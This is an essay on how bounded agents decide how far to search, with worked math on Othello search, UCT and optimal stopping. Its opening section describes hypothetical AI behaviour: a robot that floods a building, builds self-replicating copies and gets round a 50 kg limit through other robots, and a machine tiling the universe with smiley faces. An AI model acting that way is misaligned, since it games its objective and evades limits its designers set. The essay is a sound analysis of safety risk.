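# How bounded agents decide how far to search, and whether high stakes make their solutions extreme

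## The claim that high stakes bring extreme solutions, and the ideas it rests on

People, firms and computer programs all have limited time, memory and computing power, so at some point they have to stop thinking and act. Such agents are called bounded agents, and deciding what to think about and when to stop is called metareasoning. Under the standard theory of metareasoning, an agent should keep thinking as long as the benefit of another step outweighs the time and computing power it uses, which seems to imply longer and wider searches when more is at stake. This is sensible advice for a person choosing a surgeon, but it could be a problem for an artificial agent with a badly worded goal, because a wider search may turn up solutions that fit the wording but that nobody wanted.

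Suppose someone tells a robot to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water. The robot's programmer has turned the instruction into a score that goes up with the amount of water in unbroken contact with the inside of the cauldron. Four thousand buckets score higher than four, so the plan with the highest score floods the building.

The story comes from *Edge instantiation*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, set out much of his thinking. Edge instantiation is the claim that, for most goals people might write down for a machine or teach it, the highest-scoring solution lies at a far edge of the range of possible solutions. To the people who set the goal, that solution looks like a bizarre instance of what they asked for, or not like an instance at all. An extreme solution, in this sense, scores very well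 on the stated objective and is far from what people would ordinarily do or accept.

Yudkowsky's other main example comes from a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines could learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers could then make happiness, as recognized by those machines, the goal of more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful enough machine would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. They would be microscopic because, if more smiles score higher, each smile should take up as little room as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has made the general point that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left out of the score to extreme values. The problem therefore comes from maximizing as well as from ambiguity about what counts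 as a smile. A machine that picked at random among all the things one could call a smile might sometimes surprise its makers, but a machine that picks the top scorer will do so systematically.

In a reply that Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard objected that a recognizer good enough for a superintelligent machine would exceed human accuracy and would certainly not mistake tiny pictures for people. That seems a fair answer to the example but a weaker one to the general claim. Of the things the better recognizer still accepts, the easiest to produce in bulk may be odd in a way that nobody foresaw. Similarly, when the cauldron robot's programmer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other robots, which build more robots, and they do the carrying.

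The obvious repair is to use a satisficing agent, which accepts a solution that is good enough instead of holding out for the best one. Arbital covers two versions. In one, the cauldron counts as full at four buckets and extra water earns nothing. The robot can still raise the chance that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99% by building copies of itself that keep refilling it, in case one of them breaks down or something removes the water. In the other version, the robot accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Adding four buckets and shutting down passes, but so does flooding the room, and the rule doesn't favour the modest plan. If an earlier stage of the program ranks plans by another measure, such as how little disk space they use, the robot may choose the flood. This second failure requires some bad luck in how the program generates plans, while building the refilling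 copies follows directly from the goal.

Yudkowsky offers this as a hypothesis about advanced agents and expects the problem to be much less severe in weaker ones. He also assumes that an agent can be very capable without caring what its designers meant, and that human values are too complex for anyone to write down in full. If they were simple enough to write down, the highest-scoring outcome would also be the best one.

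A flawed goal can also lead to bad solutions that aren't extreme. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, use the broader term specification gaming for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They mention King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the right answers. Copying is an obvious idea that takes little search to find, so a limit on search does not protect against bad solutions of that kind.

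### The objection from limited search

Edge instantiation is a claim about the highest-scoring solution, which no real machine finds. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that always taking the action with the highest expected value is computationally intractable, so any physical system with goals can only approximate it. Grace calls such systems pseudo-agents and places them on a rough spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, then a thermostat that also controls the windows, and much further along, a system that would influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees.

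Grace suspects that a lot of useful work needs only the lower part of this range. Her example is a machine that tidies a house using a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as moving north if the body is in the hallway. No process inside the machine searches for ways to make the house tidy, so there is no reason to expect it to find strange new ones. She adds that buyers might well prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She offers that last point as anecdote, and she concedes that humans already seem close enough to the maximizing end to be alarming.

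Limiting search also protects an agent from its own errors in rating plans. Any rating procedure makes errors, and an agent that picks the top-rated plan tends to pick one that is overrated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. Someone choosing among three research projects may pass over the best one because she was grumpy when she considered it, but this does little harm. A machine that compared every possible sequence of actions would have a much worse problem, because some sequences would happen to break its rating procedure and get the top ratings as a result. A sensible agent has reason to avoid searching for such plans, since it can predict that a plan rated highly only because of an error will not deliver what it cares about. It can also act on that prediction, because it can choose what to think about next.

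This is convincing when the fault lies in the agent's estimates, but it seems much less so when the fault lies in the goal. The robot that floods the building has made no error, judged by its goal, and no amount of reflection on its reasoning would give it grounds to stop considering the plan.

A more recent essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, applies a related idea to AI systems of intermediate capability. It responds to the case for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The essay grants that the worry about alien motives has force, but argues that developers don't need to build systems with long-term goals that would stay safe under extremely hard optimization. If that is right, much depends on how hard such systems actually optimize, and when.

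### How far to search is itself a choice

A machine that does metareasoning decides case by case whether to keep searching, so its limit on search varies. The objection assumes that this limit is a fixed property of the machine.

The refilling copies illustrate how this might work. Suppose a full cauldron is worth 100 points to the robot, and working out the plan with the copies would take time and computing power worth 1 point. (The point values are invented for illustration.) The plan raises the chance of success by 0.09 percentage points, which is worth 0.09 points, so the robot should stop at four buckets. If a full cauldron is worth 10,000 points instead, the same improvement is worth 9 points, and the robot should keep searching and find the copies. Its goal and abilities are the same in both cases. A real agent would find the decision harder, because it would have to guess the size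 of the improvement before finding the plan.

Arbital describes a similar idea, in which an agent's solutions look normal to people until it becomes able to search a wider range, and then look extreme. Yudkowsky is describing growth in ability, for instance after an AI has improved itself. If the reply to the objection is correct, higher stakes could have the same effect on an agent whose ability stays constant.

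Spelled out, the reply needs five premises:

1. The agent goes on searching while the value of computation is positive, that is, while it expects another step of thought to improve its decision by more than the step costs.
2. The value of computation rises with the stakes.
3. More search yields candidates (possible solutions or actions) that lie further from the ordinary.
4. Under a flawed objective, such candidates are harmful.
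5. What is high-stakes for the AI is high-stakes for people.

Together, these ideas imply that a misdirected AI would search most widely, and act most strangely, in the decisions that matter most to people. The limits on its search would therefore protect people least in those decisions. If this is false, a misdirected AI might still be dangerous, but about equally so in small matters and large ones.

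Each case that follows tests one or more of these premises, and there are reasons to doubt every one. The account of when agents stop searching describes an ideal that many systems don't come close to. Grace's house-tidying machine never decides how long to think. In other systems, a designer may have fixed the length of the search beforehand, regardless of how important the question is.

Higher stakes don't always make computation more valuable, either. When someone chooses between two identical sealed boxes, further thought is worth nothing, even if the prize is multiplied by a hundred. Eric Horvitz observed in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) that the loss from delaying an action depends on the stakes and urgency of the decision. A doctor with a patient in intensive care has more reason to think carefully than a doctor filling in a form,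 but less time to do it. Higher stakes lengthen the search only if they increase the benefit of further thought by more than they increase the loss from delay.

Of the ideas behind the claim, perhaps the least clear is that more search produces stranger candidates. An agent with extra time can generate new candidates or scrutinize the ones it already has. A robot with a lot at stake in filling a cauldron might recount its buckets and check for leaks. Early theory does not settle the question. Horvitz divided reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, updating beliefs and making the decision, and he noted that there was no formal theory of problem formulation. Engineers asked experts to list the relevant possibilities. A theory that starts from such a list can help an agent decide how long to study it, but gives little guidance on what a longer search would add.

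Unusual candidates are the source of discoveries when the objective is good, and they do harm only when it is wrong in a way that matters. Grace doubts that learned goals must contain large errors. She notes that a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but systems that learn from pictures of faces almost never do, and AI systems might learn human values about as well as these systems learn faces. Her evidence concerns faces generated in the ordinary way. It doesn't show whether a learned standard remains accurate for things that a search selected because they score highly on it, which is roughly what Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

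Finally, how far the agent searches depends on the stakes as measured by its own objective, which may differ from the stakes for people. A full cauldron could add 10,000 points to the robot's score while its owner hardly cares, and a decision on which lives depend could barely change that score. If the two kinds of stakes were unrelated, extreme solutions would still occur, but they wouldn't cluster in the decisions that people care about most.

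### Where the ideas come from

The theory of bounded agents began as a criticism of economics. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon argued that a theory of choice should take account of how choosers simplify a situation to fit their computing capacity. He soon introduced the term satisficing for settling for an option that is good enough. The statistician I. J. Good kept the idea of maximizing, but under his Type II rationality the agent also counts the time and effort of its own deliberation. Horvitz applied this thinking to medical AI programs, where a complete calculation of the probabilities could take longer than the decision allowed. He argued that a rough method can then have a higher expected value than a full analysis, even when its answer is known to be imperfect. A year later, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy described anytime algorithms, which a user can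 stop at any moment and which give better answers the longer they run. Whoever runs such an algorithm must constantly decide whether to stop, and *Metareasoning*, an introduction to the field, treats the choice between acting and thinking further as the most basic one in metareasoning.

Around the same time, Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could put a value on each step of its own search. Estimating that value also takes computation, and an agent that evaluated every computation before doing it would never get started. One way around this is to judge whole programs instead of single steps. A program is bounded optimal if it does best in its environment among all the programs its machine can run, and it need not do any metareasoning if a simple reflex works as well. Psychologists then took up the idea. A 2016 talk, *Bounded Optimality and Rational Metareasoning in Human Cognition*,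 argued that people look irrational partly because researchers hold them to an unrealistic standard, and that several well-known rules of thumb are bounded optimal under certain assumptions. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this into resource-rational analysis, which explains human thinking as the best use of limited cognitive resources. Perfect metareasoning is intractable, yet people still manage to adjust their effort. In *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people may choose among only a handful of ways of thinking, such as a fast one that makes more errors and a slow one that makes fewer. Such an agent would presumably respond to rising stakes in jumps, and once it had switched to its slowest method, higher stakes would not make it search longer.

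## An Othello program that puts a value on each step of its search

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of search as a decision, just like a move on the board. Russell and Wefald tested their method of valuing computations on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs and flip the opposing discs they trap. Their program, MGSS*, satisfies the first premise of the argument by design, because it keeps searching as long as the estimated benefit of the next step outweighs the time it takes.

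Programs for games like Othello look ahead through a tree of positions. The current position is the root, the program's legal moves lead to the first layer, the opponent's replies lead to the second, and the layers continue to alternate. The tree soon becomes too big to search to the end of the game, so the program stops early and applies an evaluation function, a quick estimate of how good a position is. It then works back to the root, assuming that it will choose the highest-valued move on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest-valued one. The standard method, alpha-beta search, skips branches that it can prove irrelevant to the result and usually looks a fixed number of moves ahead, whether the choice is obvious or very close.

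MGSS* has no fixed search depth. For each position at the edge of its tree, it estimates how much searching further there would improve its final choice of move, then subtracts a penalty for the time required. It examines the position with the highest result, updates its estimates and repeats. When no position has a positive result, it plays the move that currently looks best. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, Michael Frank, a computer scientist at MIT who surveyed this line of work, credits its two designers with the first principled rule for deciding when to stop searching, but criticizes other parts of the program.

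### What a step of search is worth

Suppose the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and the program is considering a search step that would revise its estimate of another move to a new value, x. The program doesn't know x in advance, but it can assign probabilities to the possible values using statistics Russell and Wefald gathered on how Othello positions compare with the best position one move later. Let p be the resulting probability density for x.

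If x turns out to be below α, the program plays the same move as before and the step has gained it nothing. If x is above α, the program switches to the rival and gains x − α. Weighting each possible gain by its probability and adding them up gives the formula that appears in a follow-up paper by Russell, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990):

expected benefit = ∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, from x = α to infinity.

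The value of computation is this benefit less the cost of the step.

For example, say the best move is worth 0.60, and the rival's value after the step is normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The rival overtakes the best move if its value comes out more than one standard deviation above the mean. This happens about 16% of the time, and the average margin is then about 0.05. For a normal distribution, the integral equals σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))], where σ is the standard deviation, z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and α, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. Here that is 0.10 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about 0.0083. The step is worth taking only if the time it takes is worth less than that. The benefit is very sensitive to the spread, and halving the standard deviation to 0.05 cuts it to about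 0.0004, a twentieth as much.

A step can also revise the value of the current best move. If the new value x stays above β, the value of the second-best move, the program keeps its choice. If x falls below β, the program switches and gets β instead of x, so the expected benefit of the step is the integral of p(x)(β − x) from minus infinity to β. With the earlier numbers reversed, so that the best move's new value has a mean of 0.60 and the second-best move stays at 0.50, the benefit is again 0.0083, which means that in this symmetrical case examining the best move is worth exactly as much as examining the second-best.

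*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) covers both cases with a single formula. It takes the expected value of the move that will look best after the step and subtracts the value of the move that looks best now. This gives the same result as treating the cases separately, as long as the program's estimates are right on average, so that it doesn't expect the step to raise or lower them. An uncorrected evaluation function may well fail this condition for the move that looks best now, because of the optimizer's curse.

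Every gain in these formulas is a difference between two values, so multiplying the values in the example by a hundred would raise the benefit from 0.0083 to 0.83, while the penalty for taking the step would stay the same. This is the simplest form of the premise that the value of computation rises with the stakes. But a benefit of zero stays at zero, as with the two identical sealed boxes, so the effect of higher stakes depends heavily on how often the benefit is zero.

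### Steps that cannot change the choice

The clearest case is a player with only one legal move. Every step of search is then worth nothing, so MGSS* should move immediately, while plain alpha-beta would still search to its full depth.

Steps deeper in the tree can also be pointless. Suppose again that the best move is worth 0.60, and that the opponent has three possible replies to the rival move, which leave the program with 0.50, 0.55 and 0.70. The rival is worth 0.50, because the program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it. Looking further into either of the other two replies can't raise the rival's value, because the opponent can still choose the 0.50 reply. If either drops below 0.50, the rival only gets worse. And if the 0.50 reply turns out to be much better for the program, the opponent will switch to the 0.55 reply, which still leaves the rival short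 of 0.60. No single step below this move can change the program's choice, so the program can ignore the whole branch for now.

Russell turned this kind of reasoning into four tests for positions that follow a rival move:

- The position before it must have passed the tests too, unless that position is the root.
- If it is the program's turn, the position must be the worst for the program among the opponent's replies found so far.
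- If it is the opponent's turn, the position must be able to become better than what the program could already get by playing differently earlier in the branch.
- The most that the position could do for the rival, given the opponent's other replies, must exceed α.

Expanding a position that fails any of these tests has an expected benefit of exactly zero. The tests only compare numbers, so the program can discard large parts of the tree without computing an integral for each position. Alpha-beta search prunes in a similar way, but it aims to find the exact value of the best move, while MGSS* only has to identify which move to play.

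The formula also separates the value of a step from the amount of information it gives. Tuisov describes a decision that depends on two unknown yes-or-no facts. For example, suppose the first is a coin toss that hardly matters, and the second has a 10% chance of being true and matters a hundred times as much. Finding out the first gives more information, but finding out the second improves the decision twenty times as much. Likewise, novelty alone gives a position no value to the program. A program that follows the formula will examine a strange move only if the move has some chance of beating the current one. Whether a longer search turns up strange candidates therefore depends on whether any of the promising ones are strange. Othello is not much of a test of this, because the rules supply the full list of moves.

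### The results against alpha-beta search

Russell and Wefald report that the original MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while examining significantly fewer positions. Each step of MGSS* generated every continuation from a position. Russell's improved version, MGSS2, looks at one continuation at a time, so it can abandon a position halfway through if the position turns out not to matter or if a few continuations already give a good estimate.

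To do this, the program needs a value for a position when it has examined only some of the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has n replies whose values are independent draws from the same distribution, and Q(x) is the chance that a given reply's value is at most x. The chance that the lowest value is at most x is then 1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ. For example, if the opponent has ten replies with values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the lowest of the first six is −1.7, the position is worth about −1.77, because one of the four unseen replies could be lower.

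Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search from randomly generated starting positions, with the two programs taking turns to play black.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins, MGSS2 | Wins, alpha-beta | Positions, MGSS2 | Positions, alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

These results come from only 24 games. If MGSS2 and its opponent were equally good, MGSS2 would win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven, so the 6–2 score is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. Russell had also adjusted the time penalty for each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, and he described the results as preliminary.

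The counts of positions are more convincing, because luck is unlikely to explain a gap of about 5 to 1 at depth 2 and about 60 to 1 at depth 6. But they don't show that MGSS2 was faster. Frank makes this point about the original program, whose running time grew more than proportionally with the size of its tree. If estimating the value of searching a position takes much longer than evaluating the position, a program can examine far fewer positions and still take longer to move.

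The table also provides a rough test of the first two premises. To match the stronger opponent, Russell presumably gave time less weight relative to the outcome of the game, and as a result MGSS2 examined at least eight times as many positions. It chose what to examine in the same way in both matches.

### Why the program stops too early

No single step could lift the rival move with three replies above 0.60, but two steps could. If further search raised the 0.50 reply to 0.68 and the 0.55 reply to 0.66, the rival would be worth 0.66 and the program should play it. MGSS* misses this possibility because it values each step as if it had to move immediately afterwards. This is the single-step, or myopic, assumption, and it gives the program's name its "SS". The "MG" stands for "meta-greedy", which means that the program compares single steps instead of planning a sequence of them. *Rational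 Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, distinguishes the two assumptions.

At least in this example, the assumption pushes the program towards checking its favourite move and away from reconsidering alternatives. The program would still have reason to check the favourite, because a single strong reply by the opponent is enough to refute it, but it would not search the rival again unless the favourite's value fell.

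Russell and Wefald themselves called the single-step assumption untenable in general. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proved that the myopic rule, which relies on this assumption, sometimes stops computing when the best possible policy would continue, but never continues when that policy would stop.

They also measured how much this matters in a problem with 25 options, each with an unknown success rate. Before choosing one, the program could run simulated trials of any option, with a fixed penalty per trial. Suppose one option is known to succeed 60% of the time and another has succeeded in five trials out of ten. If every success rate was equally likely at the start, the estimate for the second option is 6/12, or 0.50. One more success would raise it only to 7/13, or 0.54, and it would take four in a row to get past 0.60. Since one trial can't change the choice,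 the myopic rule gives the next trial a benefit of zero and stops, even if the penalty is tiny. In the experiment, this made its performance level off as the penalty shrank. A "blinkered" rule, which looks any number of trials ahead but considers only one option at a time, did significantly better.

Reducing the resources each trial uses by a factor of a hundred has the same effect on the decision to continue as making the outcome a hundred times more important. A myopic agent that is stuck in this way will stay stuck when the stakes rise, so it responds less to stakes than the ideal theory implies. I wouldn't count on this as a safeguard, since the same flaw makes the agent worse at its job and gives designers a reason to fix it.

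One way to fix it is to account for the thinking an agent can do later. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, illustrate this with two rooms, one containing two boxes of money and the other five. You choose a room and then open one box. If you must choose the box blindly, the rooms are equally good. If you can peek into every box once inside, the room with five is better. With amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100, the best of two boxes contains $67 on average and the best of five $83. They call the first way of valuing a room static and the second dynamic. An agent that can do some, but not unlimited, thinking later should value its options somewhere between the two.

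### The cost of deciding what to compute

Looking further ahead also makes each estimate take more computation. Sezener and Dayan note that searching over whole sequences of future computations adds to the work by introducing another level of metareasoning. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) acknowledges that its more accurate values require a large amount of computation, which limits their immediate practical use.

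If the agent also has to decide whether each estimate is worth making, it faces an endless series of such decisions, which philosophers call the regress problem. Thorstad (2022) treats this as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality.

MGSS* avoids the regress because it never checks whether valuing a search step is worth the computation it takes. Russell and Wefald did the hard reasoning in advance, when they derived the formula and collected the statistics, and the program only applies the results. MGSS2 doesn't make this check either. It uses tables prepared beforehand, and where an exact calculation would need unrealistically large tables, it keeps only the part of the calculation with the largest effect.

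In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian say that choosing the best computations is often harder than the problem the computations are meant to solve. They see no reason to suppose that the usual approximations are the best available. They propose bounded optimality instead, which evaluates a program as a whole, including the time it spends on metareasoning. They constructed provably bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with an automated mail sorter as the example, but this falls far short of a general method for designing agents.

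An agent can also learn which computations are useful. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) take this approach in *Learning to Select Computations* because choosing computations optimally is intractable. Once the agent has learned a good rule, applying it takes little computation. Whether the agent would search longer when more is at stake presumably depends on its training. If every training problem was worth the same amount, it has had no opportunity to learn to do so.

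### Why bandit rules solve a different problem

Many later game programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out a large number of simulated games from the current position and averages the results. The best-known rule for choosing what to simulate next is UCT. At each position it selects the move with the highest score, where

score = average result so far + c × √(2 log N / n).

N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant the programmer sets. The second term is a bonus for moves the program has rarely tried.

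The rule comes from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and wants to win as much as possible over a long series of pulls. The gambler loses money on each pull of a bad machine. When a Go program simulates a loss, it uses up only time, because only the move it finally plays has consequences. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit rules therefore investigate moves with low current estimates too little, and that they include no rule for stopping, because the gambler never has to stop.

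They also ignore what else is available. In an example from Hay and colleagues, a risky option is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, a steadier one is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and a third has a known value. For a fee of 0.2, the agent can find out what the risky or the steadier option is worth. If the known option is worth 0, the agent should investigate the risky option first. If the known option is worth 1, it should start with the steadier one, because it can take the known option if the steadier one turns out to be worth only 0.25. A rule that scores each option only on its own record can't make this switch. Tuisov shows that UCT can be derived from the value of computation through a series of approximations that discard, among other things, the size of the gaps between the available moves.

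UCT has nevertheless been very successful, and it takes much less work to apply. A program that runs it for a fixed number of simulations doesn't satisfy the first premise, because someone else has decided how long it should search.

Hay and colleagues modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to make that decision itself. It chose simulations at the root by their estimated value and used UCT further down the tree. It stopped when no simulation seemed worth the computation, and saved unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9×9 board, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary UCT version when both had a nominal budget of 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with much lower or higher budgets, and UCT was not Pachi's strongest engine.

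## How much more an agent computes when the stakes rise a hundredfold

The Go program that Hay and colleagues modified would presumably have run more simulations before each move if the game had mattered a hundred times as much. In simple models of an ideal agent, a hundredfold rise in the stakes can multiply the best amount of computation by less than three, by about ten or by ten thousand, and in some decisions it makes no difference.

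### Only the ratio of stakes to cost matters

Hay and colleagues prove that the net value of any policy for choosing computations has a simple form:

net value = V − c × E[N].

V is the expected value of the option the agent finally picks, c is the cost of one computation, and E[N] is the expected number of computations. Multiplying every payoff by k turns V into kV and leaves the cost of a computation as it was, so

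net value = kV − c × E[N] = k × (V − (c/k) × E[N]).

The k outside the brackets multiplies every policy's result equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The expression inside the brackets is the original problem with c/k in place of c. An agent facing stakes a hundred times higher should therefore behave exactly like one whose computations cost a hundredth as much, since only the ratio of stakes to cost, k/c, matters. Agents should also search longer as computing costs fall, even if the stakes stay the same.

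For example, say a quick policy runs 10 computations on average and ends up with an option worth 0.60, while a careful policy runs 200 and ends up with one worth 0.65. If each computation subtracts 0.001 from the payoff, the quick policy nets 0.59 and the careful one 0.45. With payoffs a hundred times larger and the same deduction per computation, the quick policy nets 59.99 and the careful one 64.80. Keeping the original payoffs and reducing the deduction to 0.00001 gives 0.5999 and 0.6480, which are the same results divided by 100.

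When the stakes rise, the best average amount of computation rises or stays the same, provided that the penalty for each computation doesn't change. If the careful policy's better choice already justifies the extra computations, it justifies them even more when that choice matters a hundred times as much. This supports the second premise of the argument.

Hay and colleagues also limit how much the agent should compute. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent could expect to do if it knew the true value of every option before choosing. The agent can always act at once, and computing can't gain it more than perfect information would, so it should never plan to spend more than that value on computing. In symbols, E[N] is at most k/c times the value of perfect information, measured before the payoffs are multiplied by k.

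### Examining the options the agent already has

In one model, an agent chooses between an option known to succeed half the time and an option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A success is worth 1. The agent can simulate the unknown option before choosing, but each simulation subtracts 0.001 from its result. Learning the exact success rate would raise its expected result from 0.5 to 0.625, a gain of 0.125, so it should run no more than 125 simulations on average.

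Hay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of simulations in this model. If the known option succeeds with probability λ, the best policy never runs more than λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations. With λ = 1/2 and c = 0.001, the limit is 247. When the stakes rise a hundredfold, it becomes 24,997. An agent will usually do best to stop far below these limits.

An agent that has to fix the number of simulations in advance gives an idea of how far below. If it runs an odd number n, its expected gain works out at

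gain = 1/8 × (1 − 1/(n + 2)).

One simulation brings 0.083, two-thirds of what perfect knowledge would bring, and nine bring 0.114. The remaining shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the value of one more simulation shrinks roughly as 1/n². The best number of simulations is the point where that value equals the cost, at about √(k/8c) − 2. This is 9 at the original stakes and 109 when the stakes are a hundred times higher. An agent that could stop after any simulation would do at least as well, because it could quit early when the answer became clear.

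The number of simulations grows only as the square root of the stakes because later simulations mostly help the agent choose between options of nearly equal value. The closer two options are in value, the more evidence it takes to tell them apart, and the less it matters which one the agent picks.

The same thing happens with noisy, normally distributed evidence. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, studied marketers who try two versions of an email on some of their customers and then send the better one to everyone else. The number of customers acts as the stakes. The test has a cost because some of the people in it get the worse version. Let s be the spread of individual responses and σ the spread of the versions' true values. If the marketer has no reason to favour either version, testing each one on n customers raises the expected value per remaining customer by

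(σ/√π) / √(1 + s²/(nσ²)).

Feit and Berman find that the best n is always less than √N × s/(2σ), where N is the total number of customers. When s is ten times σ, their formula puts the best n at about 431 customers per version for a list of 10,000 and about 4,926 for a list of a million.

The result is much the same if each evaluation subtracts a fixed amount c from the agent's payoff. With s = σ = 1 and c = 0.001, the best plan is to evaluate each option 11 times at the original stakes and 118 times when the stakes are a hundred times as high.

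These figures rely on a narrow meaning of higher stakes, in which k multiplies the noise along with everything else. If the true values of the options are further apart but the noise stays the same, the differences are easier to see and the agent needs less evidence. In the same example, raising σ from 1 to 4 cuts the best number of evaluations per option from 11 to 6. The agent should therefore think less when the options differ more, even though people would probably say that more is at stake.

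Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, prove that the square-root rule holds for trials with many kinds of outcome as the number of patients who could benefit becomes large. In one of their examples, doctors compare a new treatment with an existing one that works half the time, and consider every success rate equally likely for the new one. The best trial has 9 people for a population of 100 patients and 99 people for a population of 10,000.

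All of this assumes that the two options might be nearly equal, but Hay and colleagues also describe a case in which they can't be. One option succeeds half the time. The other succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, and the agent initially thinks both rates equally likely. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, and each failure halves them. The agent should simulate until the numbers of successes and failures differ by a certain margin. With c = 0.001, the best margin is 5, which takes about 14 simulations on average. When the stakes are a hundred times higher, the best margin is 12, which takes about 36.

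Because the options always differ by a sixth, the chance of a wrong choice falls exponentially as evidence builds up, so each further hundredfold rise in the stakes adds about 20 simulations. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that when k/c is large and the world has finitely many possible states, the best sample size grows with the logarithm of k/c. Their result assumes the sample size is fixed in advance, but the rule is similar for an agent that can stop at any point. Checking whether a proof is valid is probably closer to this case than comparing two bridge designs, which is probably closer to the square-root one.

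The hard limit disappears here, though. If successes and failures keep alternating, the agent learns nothing overall and should keep computing for as long as this lasts. In an unlucky run, it can use more computation than the decision was worth, even with the best available policy.

### Drawing new candidates until one is good enough

An agent can also look for options it doesn't have yet. In the standard model, from Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), a searcher faces a row of closed boxes with unknown rewards. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps the best reward she has found when she stops. If the boxes all look the same from outside, the best policy is to keep opening them until a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, which Weitzman calls the reservation price.

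The threshold z is the score at which one more draw would only just pay for itself:

k × E[(X − z)⁺] = c.

X is the score of the next candidate, and (X − z)⁺ is the amount by which it beats z, or zero if it doesn't. The chance that a draw beats z determines the expected number of draws. If scores are exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, the expected improvement and the chance of beating z both equal e^(−z), so the threshold z is ln(k/c) and the expected number of draws is k/c.

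With a cost of 0.01 per draw, the results depend heavily on how the scores vary:

| Distribution of scores | Threshold, k = 1 | Threshold, k = 100 | Expected draws, k = 1 | Expected draws, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 7 | 71 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the chance that a candidate scores more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Most candidates score less than 1.5, but a very few score in the thousands. With uniform scores, an agent that has found a candidate worth 0.99 has little left to gain, because no candidate can score more than 1. With heavy-tailed scores, there is nearly always something much better left to find, so the search becomes ten thousand times as long when the stakes rise a hundredfold. Searching uses up half of the agent's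 expected winnings, whatever the stakes. The ceiling based on perfect information doesn't limit this search, because it depends on Hay and colleagues' assumption that no option can be worth more than some fixed amount, and heavy-tailed scores have no maximum.

With exponential scores, the agent does a hundred times the work to raise its expected final score from 5.6 to 10.2. The candidate it accepts is much rarer than before, since only one draw in 10,000 scores above 9.2, but it isn't necessarily strange. The model also doesn't show how a very high score on a flawed objective affects the value people care about.

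Weitzman's main contribution is a rule for searching boxes that look different from outside. Each box has its own threshold, and the searcher should open the one with the highest threshold first. In his example, a company is choosing which of two new processes to develop first. Alpha would save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega would save 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to develop and saves more on average, yet the company should start with omega. If omega succeeds, the company never has to pay for alpha. If it started with alpha and saved only 55, it would want to try omega anyway. After costs and delays, starting with omega is worth slightly more, 56.3 against 55.9.

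Raising the stakes can change the order in which the agent opens the boxes. For a box that holds a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, the threshold is R − c/(kp). For example, suppose a safe box has a 50% chance of holding 10, a long shot has a 1% chance of holding 20, and opening either costs 0.15. At the original stakes, the thresholds are 9.7 and 5, so the agent opens the safe box first and, if it finds the 10, never opens the long shot. At a hundred times the stakes, the thresholds are 9.997 and 19.85, so the agent opens the long shot first. As k/c grows, each box's place in the order comes to depend only on the best reward it could hold.

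This seems to be the best reason in these models to expect higher stakes to lead an agent to unusual solutions. The reason is limited, because a long shot may be an ordinary idea that rarely works.

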